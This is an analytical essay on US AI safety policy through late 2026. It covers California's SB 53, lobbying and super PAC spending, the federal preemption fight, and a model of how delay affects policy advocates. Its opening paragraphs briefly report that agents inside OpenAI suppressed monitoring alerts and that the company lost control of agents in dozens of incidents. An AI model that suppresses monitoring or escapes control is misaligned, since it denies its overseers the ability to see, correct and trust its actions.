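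Outsiders cannot easily tell how well companies have complied with SB 53, because incident reports and summaries of internal risks are confidential. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. That behaviour comes closer to the law's category for deceptive models, but outsiders cannot know whether OpenAI filed a report. The state must publish its first anonymised summary by January 2027.

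Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November under California's existing general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and endangered people by testing models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The unfair competition law also forbids business practices that violate other statutes, so a violation of SB 53 could still support the case.

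These older laws let the state act even though SB 53's reporting rule did not apply. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had disclosed only 27. Unfair competition carries a fine of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000, though other ways of counting could produce far larger sums. The court orders Bonta wants could matter more, since they would force OpenAI to change how it tests models. But a lawsuit can take years and decides only what one company must do, whereas SB 1047 would have set rules in advance for every company it covered.

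By late 2026, the larger threat to the state laws came from the federal government. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* called it unclear whether the government would challenge them under a presidential order aimed at state AI rules.

### A lost year, or a law that could pass?

The effect of the veto varied by provision. SB 1047's main duties would have begun in January 2025 and SB 53's began in January 2026, so published safety plans arrived a year late. Compulsory audits will arrive two years late. None of the three states has revived the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown duty or the heavy fines. Groups that wanted the state to be able to stop a dangerous release therefore lost nearly everything they had won in the legislature, while those that cared mainly about transparency lost little.

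People who think the defeat was useful can point to the eleven extra votes in the Assembly and to the states that copied SB 53. They can also argue that SB 1047 would have been an easier target for lawsuits and for Congress. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. On this view, legislators learned from the fight over SB 1047, and the working group supplied a text that the governor had in effect commissioned.

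However, SB 53 was also easier to pass because it required less, so its success doesn't prove that SB 1047 had to fail first. If Wiener had offered a transparency bill in August 2024, Newsom might have signed it then. In that case, Wiener lost a year by pursuing a bill that was too ambitious for this governor. Records of the talks between their offices in the summer of 2024 would help to settle this, especially any list of changes that would have won Newsom's signature. Comparing legislators' votes on the two bills would also help. If the extra support for SB 53 came mainly from legislators who had abstained or voted no in 2024, researchers could ask whether the weaker text or the year of debate had persuaded them. If it came mainly from members who took their seats after the 2024 election, the defeat probably changed few minds.

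The 2027 session will provide stronger evidence. California gets a new governor in January, because term limits prevent Newsom from serving again, and the state's first recommendations on updating SB 53's definitions are due the same month. Legislators will also have the Hugging Face hack as an example of what SB 53 missed. If they restore liability or a limit on risky releases, the veto will have delayed the strongest provisions by about three years. If the governor asks for these provisions and legislators refuse because companies have already built their procedures around SB 53, the weaker law will have become entrenched. A refusal by the new governor would be harder to interpret, since a governor's veto also stopped SB 1047.

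## Industry lobbying and the contest over US federal law

Congress could override the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and much of the AI industry has pressed it to do so. By early December 2026 it had neither overridden them nor passed a federal safety law, so companies that dislike regulation had got only part of what they wanted. This mixed result is relevant to the claim that policy windows close because industry organises, which usually assumes that the side with more money wins.

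### The rise in lobbying

AI lobbying in Washington grew quickly after ChatGPT's release. *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), counted the federal lobbyists whose disclosure filings mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. The number had been roughly flat from 2020 until the release.

| | Lobbyists on AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists | Increase on the year before |
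|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | 66% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | 40% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | 15% |

The fastest growth came in 2023, before any strong federal safety bill had come close to a vote. Most of the people companies hired were probably not new to Washington. Between 2022 and 2025, the total number of federal lobbyists rose by about 1,000, while the number working on AI rose by more than 2,200. Unless turnover was very high, over half of the increase in AI lobbyists must have come from existing lobbyists who added AI to their work. A company can hire such people in weeks and avoid most of the delay that a new advocacy group faces.

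Tanglis and O'Grady also found that the number of organisations lobbying on AI more than tripled, from just over 300 in 2022 to more than 1,000 in 2025. OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks money in politics, reports lower figures. It counted 460 organisations in 2023, an increase of over 190 per cent, which implies fewer than 160 in 2022 (ABC News, *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*). It counted 648 in 2024 (Tech Edition, *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty*, 2025).

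These counts measure interest in AI policy, and not all of it is hostile to regulation. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 per cent of the lobbyist hiring in 2025, but many of them have little to do with building AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that the Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million that year. The association wants Congress to protect copyright against AI developers. Public Citizen blames lobbyists for holding back federal regulation, but its data show only that lobbying grew while Congress did little.

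Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. This figure excludes companies' own lobbying staff and includes some work on other subjects, because the filings do not separate it from AI work. AI developers still spend less than the older technology companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

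A latecomer can buy some of this access fairly cheaply. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) found that more than 100 organisations hired lobbyists on AI for the first time in the first quarter of 2026. One of them, the chatbot company Character AI, paid its firm $40,000 for the quarter, or $160,000 a year at that rate, which many foundations could afford. Lobbyists could arrange meetings for a newcomer and warn it of upcoming developments, but it would still need a proposal worth discussing.

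In 2024, Public Citizen's research director, Mike Tanglis, told The Hill that the policies that would shape AI for the next ten years "are really being decided now". Congress has passed no general AI law since then, so people who entered federal AI policy in 2025 missed less than his warning implied.

### Election money on both sides

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, began in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose investment firm had opposed SB 1047, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. By April 2026 the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, 2026, *AI influence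 network takes shape as cash piles up*).

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced $20 million for a related non-profit, Public First Action, which opposes federal attempts to freeze state AI laws without adequate federal protections. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the midterms. Most of the money was on the side of no regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, told POGO that all of it was, but Anthropic's gift is a large exception.

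The two networks fought hardest over the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where one candidate, Alex Bores, was a co-author of the state's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, while groups that support AI safety spent $19 million in his favour, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and who promised on election night not to take his cues from either company. Leading the Future thus defeated its target, but the winner was not an opponent of regulation.

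Anthropic had announced its gift only four months before that primary. Election spending lets a latecomer take part in a political contest almost immediately, whereas the foundation in the earlier example needed 32 months to become effective. But money spent this quickly has to go to candidates who are already running.

Most of the candidates that AI groups had backed in close races lost in the November general election. The table uses figures from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), except for South Carolina, where it uses Stan's higher figure. The table also includes Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group outside the two main networks.

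| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| North Carolina District 1 | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary. Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
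| Alabama District 2 | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado District 8 | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |

These defeats are limited evidence about the AI groups' influence, because many of the candidates would probably have lost whatever the groups did. Every losing candidate in the table was a Republican, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. By late October, AI super PACs had also put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to figures from The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

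A high win rate would have been equally weak evidence of influence. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

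Super PACs may care less about who wins a race than about intimidating other politicians. White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that a main purpose of the spending on Bores was to send a message to other candidates. Influencing many members of Congress matters more than deciding one seat, because a large group of nervous legislators can keep an AI bill off the floor. If intimidation is the aim, November's results matter mainly because they make the threat less credible. Stan reports that in October even Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, enough to make some legislators cautious.

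On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. These direct votes are a much clearer sign of voters' views than any candidate's defeat, but they concerned local building and do not establish whether voters support safety rules.

### How much money usually matters

The best general evidence on lobbying comes from before AI became an issue. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki and colleagues wanted to avoid studying only famous disputes. They drew a random sample of lobbyists from disclosure filings, weighted towards the most active, and asked each which issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. They then identified every side in each dispute and more than 2,000 participating organisations and officials, interviewed over 300 people, and followed each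 issue for four years.

On about 60 per cent of the issues, policy did not change in that time. When it did change, it tended to change a lot, much as Baumgartner's earlier work on punctuated equilibrium would predict. Differences in resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time. Having more high-level officials as allies was a far better predictor of success, and the side with that advantage won more than three-quarters of the time.

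Part of the reason is that well-funded groups tend to face well-funded opponents. The sides were usually mixed coalitions, and a large company and a small charity often wanted the same result. Congress also has little time, so most proposals fail because it never gets to them. Existing policy already reflects what powerful groups won in earlier years, so the rich may find it hard to win more through a new campaign and still benefit greatly from keeping policy as it is.

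If 40 per cent of issues change within four years, and the chance of change is the same in each two-year Congress, an issue has about a 23 per cent chance of changing in any one Congress and a 64 per cent chance of changing within eight years. This rough estimate is probably too hopeful, since the easy issues change first and some of the changes are not what the campaigner wanted. Even so, it suggests that a group seeking a new law should plan for several Congresses, whether it starts early or late.

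A group that wants to block a law can lose interest in it for a year and still win, because Congress will most likely do nothing. For the same reason, it is hard to tell how much the blocking side's money contributed. A weak link between money and results also does not prove that money has no effect, because companies may spend most when they fear losing, which would make their lobbying look less effective than it is. The study also cannot count issues that powerful interests kept off the agenda, and it predates the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that allowed super PACs to emerge.

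Congress's tendency to do nothing is an obstacle for both safety advocates seeking a federal safety law and the AI industry seeking a federal law against state regulation. The existing policy is different in each case, since the first law would fill an absence of federal rules and the second would replace a growing body of state laws. The record since 2023 fits this distinction well.

### From Biden's order to the fight over preemption

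President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 bypassed Congress by using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. It required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of this reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

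Biden's AI Safety Institute survived the change of administration. In June 2025 the new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more work on competitiveness. Downs expected agencies to outlive the alarm that created them, as this one did. Safety researchers who had joined the institute no longer had Biden's executive order behind them, but they could still test models from within government.

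The industry's allies then tried to stop states from regulating AI. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state and local AI laws. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied a version of the moratorium to federal broadband funding, so states that kept regulating AI would risk losing some of that funding.

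Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors objected to the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state has a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that shortened it to five years and exempted some laws on children and creators. She abandoned the compromise within about a day because she thought the exemptions were too weak. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

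The moratorium's defeat was unusually complete for Congress, and it came when Republicans controlled both houses and the presidency. Very few voters were thinking about AI at the time. The moratorium lost because it threatened laws that influential state officials of both parties had written and wanted to keep. Pierson's argument about entrenchment usually worries people who want stricter regulation, but in this case entrenchment protected the regulation that states already had.

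The vote also helped provoke more organised opposition. Leading the Future launched the next month, and the single national rulebook was one of its main aims. In late 2025 Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill but again lacked the votes.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some broadband funding. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress to preempt the state laws.

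In March 2026, the White House proposed a framework for federal legislation. *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes lobbyists shifting their attention from the White House to the lawmakers who would have to enact it. In August, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) still described preemption as something Trump was pushing for. California's SB 53 remained in force, and New York's RAISE Act was still due to take effect in January 2027.

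The hypothetical foundation that started work when ChatGPT came out would have been ready at the end of July 2025, four weeks after the Senate vote. It would have missed Biden's order, which was signed and revoked before then. But it would have been in time for the defence bill, the December order and the 2026 framework, all of which reopened the question the Senate seemed to have settled.

### The proposals of late 2026

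Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills, according to a count that POGO cites, and about half aim to reduce harm. One of the stricter bills, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to put them through a federal evaluation programme before release. Developers that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

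On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main safety bill already before Congress. Under the draft, model evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which officials might find hard to do before anything had gone wrong. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

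In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His proposals go further than the leaked draft appears to, but an essay commits a company to less than a bill does, because nobody has yet had to decide who would order the wait or what counts as "much stronger".

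Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would be using regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, had already gone further in September, arguing that big business has no need to capture rules that it created.

The charge is stronger against some of these proposals than others. Companies of any size would have to pay for outside tests and resident evaluators, which a rich laboratory can afford more easily than a challenger. A mandatory wait would first affect whichever company had built the strongest model, and would give its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic might accept that disadvantage because it fears the alternative, or because it expects a rule to be milder than whatever Congress would pass after an accident,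 and the essay is consistent with either motive.

Sacks's reply matters more for what it suggests about the White House. In September Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, which put the heads of four leading developers on record in favour of some restraint. But Baumgartner and his co-authors found that allies in government mattered more than resources, so the developers' money and support did not necessarily bring a law close. The president was still telling foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation.

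### Whether company support widens the window

Companies that support a rule make it easier for legislators to vote for it. A senator accused of destroying a valuable industry can point out that part of the industry supports the bill. The split within the industry also weakens the threat from super PACs, because a candidate whom Leading the Future attacks may now get help from Public First, whereas before 2026 the candidate would have had none.

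The companies have so far had more visible influence on what the rules contain. In California, Anthropic came to support SB 1047 only after legislators made several changes it wanted, and OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 closely fitted the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic's leaked federal draft set a high bar for blocking a model. Each position is better for safety than plain opposition, but in each case the company supported a version it could accept.

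That influence could do the most harm through federal preemption of state law. Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors from January 2028. If Congress passed a transparency law modelled on California's SB 53 and barred states from requiring more, the new federal reporting rule would mostly repeat what the largest companies already do for California, and the Illinois audit requirement would end before the first audit took place. The same law would be an improvement if it set a minimum standard and let Illinois keep its requirement. Two bills with identical safety duties can therefore have opposite effects, and a company that backs either one can truthfully say that it supports regulation.

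Advocates can judge a company's position better by whether it keeps supporting a bill after legislators add something it dislikes, such as audits or a federal minimum that states can exceed, than by whether it supports "federal legislation" in general. Congress has not yet held a vote that would show this. Brockman's donations also make OpenAI's position harder to judge, because the company has asked Congress for mandatory rules while he, its president, helped fund the network that campaigns for light ones.

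Any bill that the current Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, including Hawley and Blumenthal's. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day, but they will need new hearings and will find different people in charge after the election. Cruz, who led the push for the moratorium as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate. That makes another attempt at broad preemption harder and gives newcomers new committee staff to meet.

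Lobbyists expected an opening even before they knew the result. Bruce Mehlman, whose firm earned more from AI lobbying than any other in the first quarter of 2026, told Oprysko that AI and China policy offered the two best chances for bipartisan legislation in 2027 and 2028. Mehlman has an obvious interest in saying so, but another lobbyist, Joseph Hoefer, had told Bloomberg Government that legislators avoid sweeping bills in a midterm year because the other party might claim the credit. Now that the midterms are over, that reason for delay is gone.

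But Trump will still be president, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both houses. The most likely route to a law is therefore a bargain in which Democrats get safety requirements and the White House gets limits on state regulation. People who have spent the past year defending state laws may have only a few months to decide how much preemption they would accept in exchange.

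## What a delay costs: a worked model and the record of groups that moved late

How much a group loses by turning to AI governance late depends on how long policy windows stay open, how soon they reopen, and how long the group takes to become effective. A simple model shows how these factors combine. The organisations that moved into policy after ChatGPT's release provide some evidence of how long it takes to become effective.

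### A window that opens and closes

Suppose the window for AI legislation is either open or closed. An open window closes at a rate of c per year, so it lasts 1/c years on average. A closed window reopens at a rate of r per year, so the average wait is 1/r years. A group becomes effective t years after the window first opens.

Let P(t) be the chance that the window is open at that point. Open windows close, which lowers P at the rate cP, and closed windows reopen, which raises it at the rate r(1 − P). The two balance when P equals r/(c + r), the share of the time that the window is open in the long run. P starts at 1, because the window starts open, and that is c/(c + r) above the long-run level. An excess of x over that level adds cx to the closings and takes rx from the reopenings, so the excess shrinks at the rate c + r. This gives

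P(t) = r/(c + r) + [c/(c + r)]e^(−(c + r)t).

A group that finds the window closed can still use a later one, if it opens before some deadline T after which a law would come too late. The group misses out altogether only if the window is closed at t, which has a chance of 1 − P(t), and stays closed for the remaining T − t years, which has a chance of e^(−r(T − t)). The chance of having any open window is therefore

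1 − [1 − P(t)]e^(−r(T − t)).

As an illustration, let c = 1 and r = 0.5, so that windows last a year on average and the gaps between them last two. Nobody has measured these rates. They roughly match the record since 2023, in which political attention lasted one to two years and returned nineteen months after the Paris summit, but one cycle is not enough to estimate a rate. There is a 79 per cent chance that the window is open after three months and a 48 per cent chance that it is open after twelve. The table adds the chance of a later window. Its last two rows change r to reflect different views of how often windows return.

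| Assumptions | Group effective at 3 months | Group effective at 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5, deadline in 3 years | 95% | 81% |
| r = 0.5, deadline in 18 months | 89% | 60% |
| r = 0.1, deadline in 3 years | 83% | 50% |
| r = 1, deadline in 3 years | 99% | 94% |

Nine months of extra delay means a loss of 14 percentage points when the deadline is three years away and 29 points when it is eighteen months away. Someone who expects dangerous AI soon therefore has much more reason to worry about a slow start than someone who expects it in the 2040s.

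These figures understate the effect of delay because a window that closes a week after the group becomes effective counts as much as one that stays open for a year, even though a week is too short to pass a law. With a three-year deadline, a group that is effective at three months can expect 14.6 months with the window open. A group that is effective at twelve months can expect 9.1, which is more than a third less.

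### What the three views would change

People who think windows close quickly and seldom return would choose a low r. If the average gap lasts ten years (r = 0.1), a group that delays by the same nine months loses 33 points. People who expect AI's progress to keep reopening the question would choose a high r, perhaps one that rises over time. If the average gap lasts one year (r = 1), the group loses about 5 points, which it might accept in exchange for better staff.

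People who fear premature law would object more to how the model counts windows than to its rates. If any law passed in the first year did as much harm as good, a group would gain nothing by being effective that year, and both groups would have the same 81 per cent chance of a useful window.

Entrenchment, by contrast, raises the cost of delay. If the first law sets the terms for later ones, a window that reopens may be worth half as much as the original. Each group's score is then the value of the best window it gets, with the original worth 1 and any later one worth 0.5. The expected score is 0.86 for the group that is effective at three months and 0.59 for the other. That loss of 0.27 is about twice as large as the 14 points in the table.

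The formula also holds c and r fixed, but campaigners try to change them. A bestselling book or a march might bring the next window forward, and an ambitious bill can provoke an industry into organising, which shortens the window for everyone. A group that works on public opinion is mostly trying to raise r, while one that drafts bills and meets congressional staff is mostly trying to lower its own t.

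### MIRI's two-year turn

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, spent most of its time from 2000 to about 2022 on the technical problem of building AI smarter than people without causing a catastrophe. It was aware of the evidence early, but began to move into policy and communication only in 2023, after concluding that technical research was progressing too slowly.

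In January 2024, MIRI announced that its first objective was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It said that ChatGPT and other developments had made policymakers more willing to discuss extinction. MIRI confirmed in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that public communication and policy change had become its top priority. In May, it said more bluntly that its goal was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

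The change took most of that year. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) reported that it had been hiring and training staff. When a reader complained that the update hardly mentioned any achievements, a member of the communications team replied that much of the year's energy had gone into "revving up". Money was not the obstacle, since MIRI had spent less than it expected and had about $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. In May 2025, sixteen months after the announcement, its governance researchers published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an agenda that still left key research questions for others to answer.

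The most visible results came in September 2025, when *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, was published. It reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI published a draft treaty alongside the book and a fuller version later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes the fuller version as halting dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe AI applications.

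By December, MIRI (2025) thought its conversations with policymakers were more productive than a year earlier, and several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. MIRI did not claim to have changed any law. It was "only just beginning" to work out specifics, such as which legislative steps would make chips report how their owners use them. It wanted to give politicians packages they could act on immediately, but did not yet have them.

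The book appeared twenty months after MIRI announced its new strategy and more than 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The 32 months that the hypothetical foundation needed in earlier sections now look realistic, even for an organisation with two decades of expertise. But MIRI also joined the working groups on the EU's code of practice, which began in the autumn of 2024, less than a year after the announcement. Commenting on somebody else's draft evidently takes far less preparation than writing a treaty. The code required risk assessments to cover loss of human control, as MIRI would have wished, but with nearly a thousand participants it is impossible to establish how much MIRI contributed to that.

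The new strategy also made MIRI's income uncertain, because donors who had paid for technical research might not pay for policy work. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI's first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million of a $6 million target. Early in 2026, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Together these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. If new staff take eighteen months to become effective, as in the foundation's case, those hired with this money will be effective in the second half of 2027.

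MIRI moved too late to offer a detailed proposal in 2023 or 2024, but it was well prepared when attention returned in 2026. That autumn, when MIRI wrote that the global conversation on AI had begun, it had a book people knew about, a draft agreement and funding for several years.

### The Center for AI Policy's short life

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a lobbying group in Washington, started much sooner after ChatGPT's release but still took a long time to build its team. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, says it launched in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It made its first professional hires that winter, and much of the original team then left. It published a model bill in April 2024, ten months after launching, and reached its full staff of ten in January 2025, after nineteen months. That month, President Trump revoked the AI executive order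 that Biden had signed when CAIP was still mostly volunteers.

The bill would have required private audits of the most advanced models and created a small federal office that could block a model's release if its audit was inadequate. It would also have given the government emergency powers over a system that was escaping control. CAIP did not ask for a pause, because congressional staff responded to the idea with "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting".

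By the spring of 2025 CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed. CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing a bill to spend $5 million on customer-screening methods for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. The bill had no other listed endorsers because too few people were doing this work, not because anyone had missed a window.

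Green-Lowe published this account as an appeal for money, warning that CAIP would otherwise close within thirty days. In June 2025, while Congress was still debating whether to freeze state AI laws, Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that CAIP had closed for lack of funding. Its full team had existed for about five months. The closure does not prove that funders undervalued lobbying in general, because they may have doubted CAIP in particular, which had hired fast and lost most of its founders.

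CAIP's history suggests adding survival to the model, because a group that becomes effective while the window is closed has to last until the window reopens. With r = 0.5, the chance of a reopening is 19 per cent within five months and 78 per cent within three years. A late starter therefore needs money for the gap between windows as well as for its first hires, and donors who want results within a year will tend to withdraw just before the group could be useful.

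Green-Lowe also writes that Congress was alarmed in the spring of 2023, but that people worried about AI safety wasted the opportunity because they had no specific proposal ready and no lobbyists to promote one. He was writing a fundraising appeal, so he had an obvious reason to say this. Congress was also probably not ready to decide anything. It held hearings, but no senior politician was building a majority for a mandatory safety law, and the Congress of 2023 and 2024 passed unusually few laws of any kind. Better preparation might have led to stronger draft bills but still no law.

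### Funders and calendar time

Money can move faster than organisations, and some funders did respond within months. In the spring of 2023 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, announced that Holden Karnofsky would take three months' leave to study safety standards that could keep laboratories from deploying dangerous systems. It also circulated a list of twelve "tentative" policy ideas by Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its AI governance grants. The ideas included licences for developing frontier models, incident reporting, and a way to shut down large training runs quickly. SB 1047 contained versions of the last two when Scott Wiener introduced it the following February.

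A year later Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, reported that Open Philanthropy had more than doubled its staff in two years, to about 110, nearly doubled its annual giving to over $750 million, and changed its priorities to expand work on global catastrophic risks. The totals cover everything the foundation supports, including global health and farm animal welfare. They show that it could give away more money, but they are little evidence of how soon its grantees in AI policy became effective.

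The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, argues in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that organisations "need calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans", so money they receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. The model can illustrate the difference for a case where a window is open now, the deadline is five years away, and a grantee needs eighteen months to become effective. At the illustrative rates, a grant today gives the grantee a 90 per cent chance of having a window, while the same grant in two years gives it a 69 per cent chance. If the deadline is three years away, the later grant arrives too late for the grantee to become effective in time.

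### How ready the proposals were in 2023

Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation* in July 2023. It was among the most detailed proposals of the first year after ChatGPT. The co-authors came from universities, research institutes and AI companies, and included Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Regulation* argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly once public.

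To deal with this, they wanted governments to set up a process for writing safety standards, require developers to register and report, and give an authority the power to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. They suggested four initial standards. Developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, use the results to decide whether to release it, and keep watching for new dangers afterwards.

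Much of this later became law in some form. The paper gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a threshold, which Biden's order used three months later and California adopted after that. A president could impose this kind of reporting duty by order, without Congress, but a legislator would have needed much more than the paper offered. It contained no draft statute, did not settle which agency should be in charge, and treated the definition of a frontier model as an open problem. It also came out seven weeks after Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that licensing might be needed, so senators who liked the idea at the hearing had no worked-out version to consider.

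Anderljung's employer, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), wrote in its annual report for 2023 that governments and companies were under pressure to act but unsure what to do. It said that concrete policy proposals were "in short supply" and that experts were hard to hire or train. GovAI trains such experts and would benefit if others shared this view, but the documents Congress produced support it. Green-Lowe notes that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal published a one-page framework in September 2023. Four other senators, including Mitt Romney, issued two pages in April 2024 and didn't turn them into a bill until that December. The bill covered only the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction.

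Europe was the exception, because it already had a bill to extend. In the United States, the first full text of a strong safety law was SB 1047, which came fourteen months after ChatGPT's release. The lack of a ready proposal, which Kingdon gives as one reason windows close, does seem to have limited what Washington could do in 2023. Someone could have prevented that by paying for legislative drafting in 2021 or 2022, when it would have been cheap but would have looked premature.

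This shortage had largely ended by June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the draft would require frontier developers to hire licensed auditors and give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. Safety advocates disagreed about whether it was good enough, and, as the headline implies, its thoroughness did not guarantee that it would advance.

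The forum post *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes the same point about the whole field. Its author counts 40 members of Congress, still only about 7 per cent, who have publicly discussed losing control of AI or AI that matches human abilities, up from a handful in early 2023. The post also estimates that American AI governance has 3.6 researchers for every advocate. A group entering the field in 2026 could therefore find plenty of policy drafts to promote but comparatively few colleagues who knew the politicians. In 2023 it would have found too few of both.

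### Whether closed windows are the main cost

In the model's first example, a group that takes twelve months to become effective has a 19 per cent chance of missing every window before the deadline. That chance would be zero if the group were effective from the start or if windows never closed. Because the risk depends on both slow preparation and closing windows, it can't sensibly be divided into a share for each.

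A group that becomes effective three months sooner raises its chance of a window from 81 to 85 per cent. If windows lasted three months longer on average, that chance would rise to 84 per cent. The gains are similar, but a single organisation can shorten its own training and hiring far more easily than it can prolong Congress's attention.

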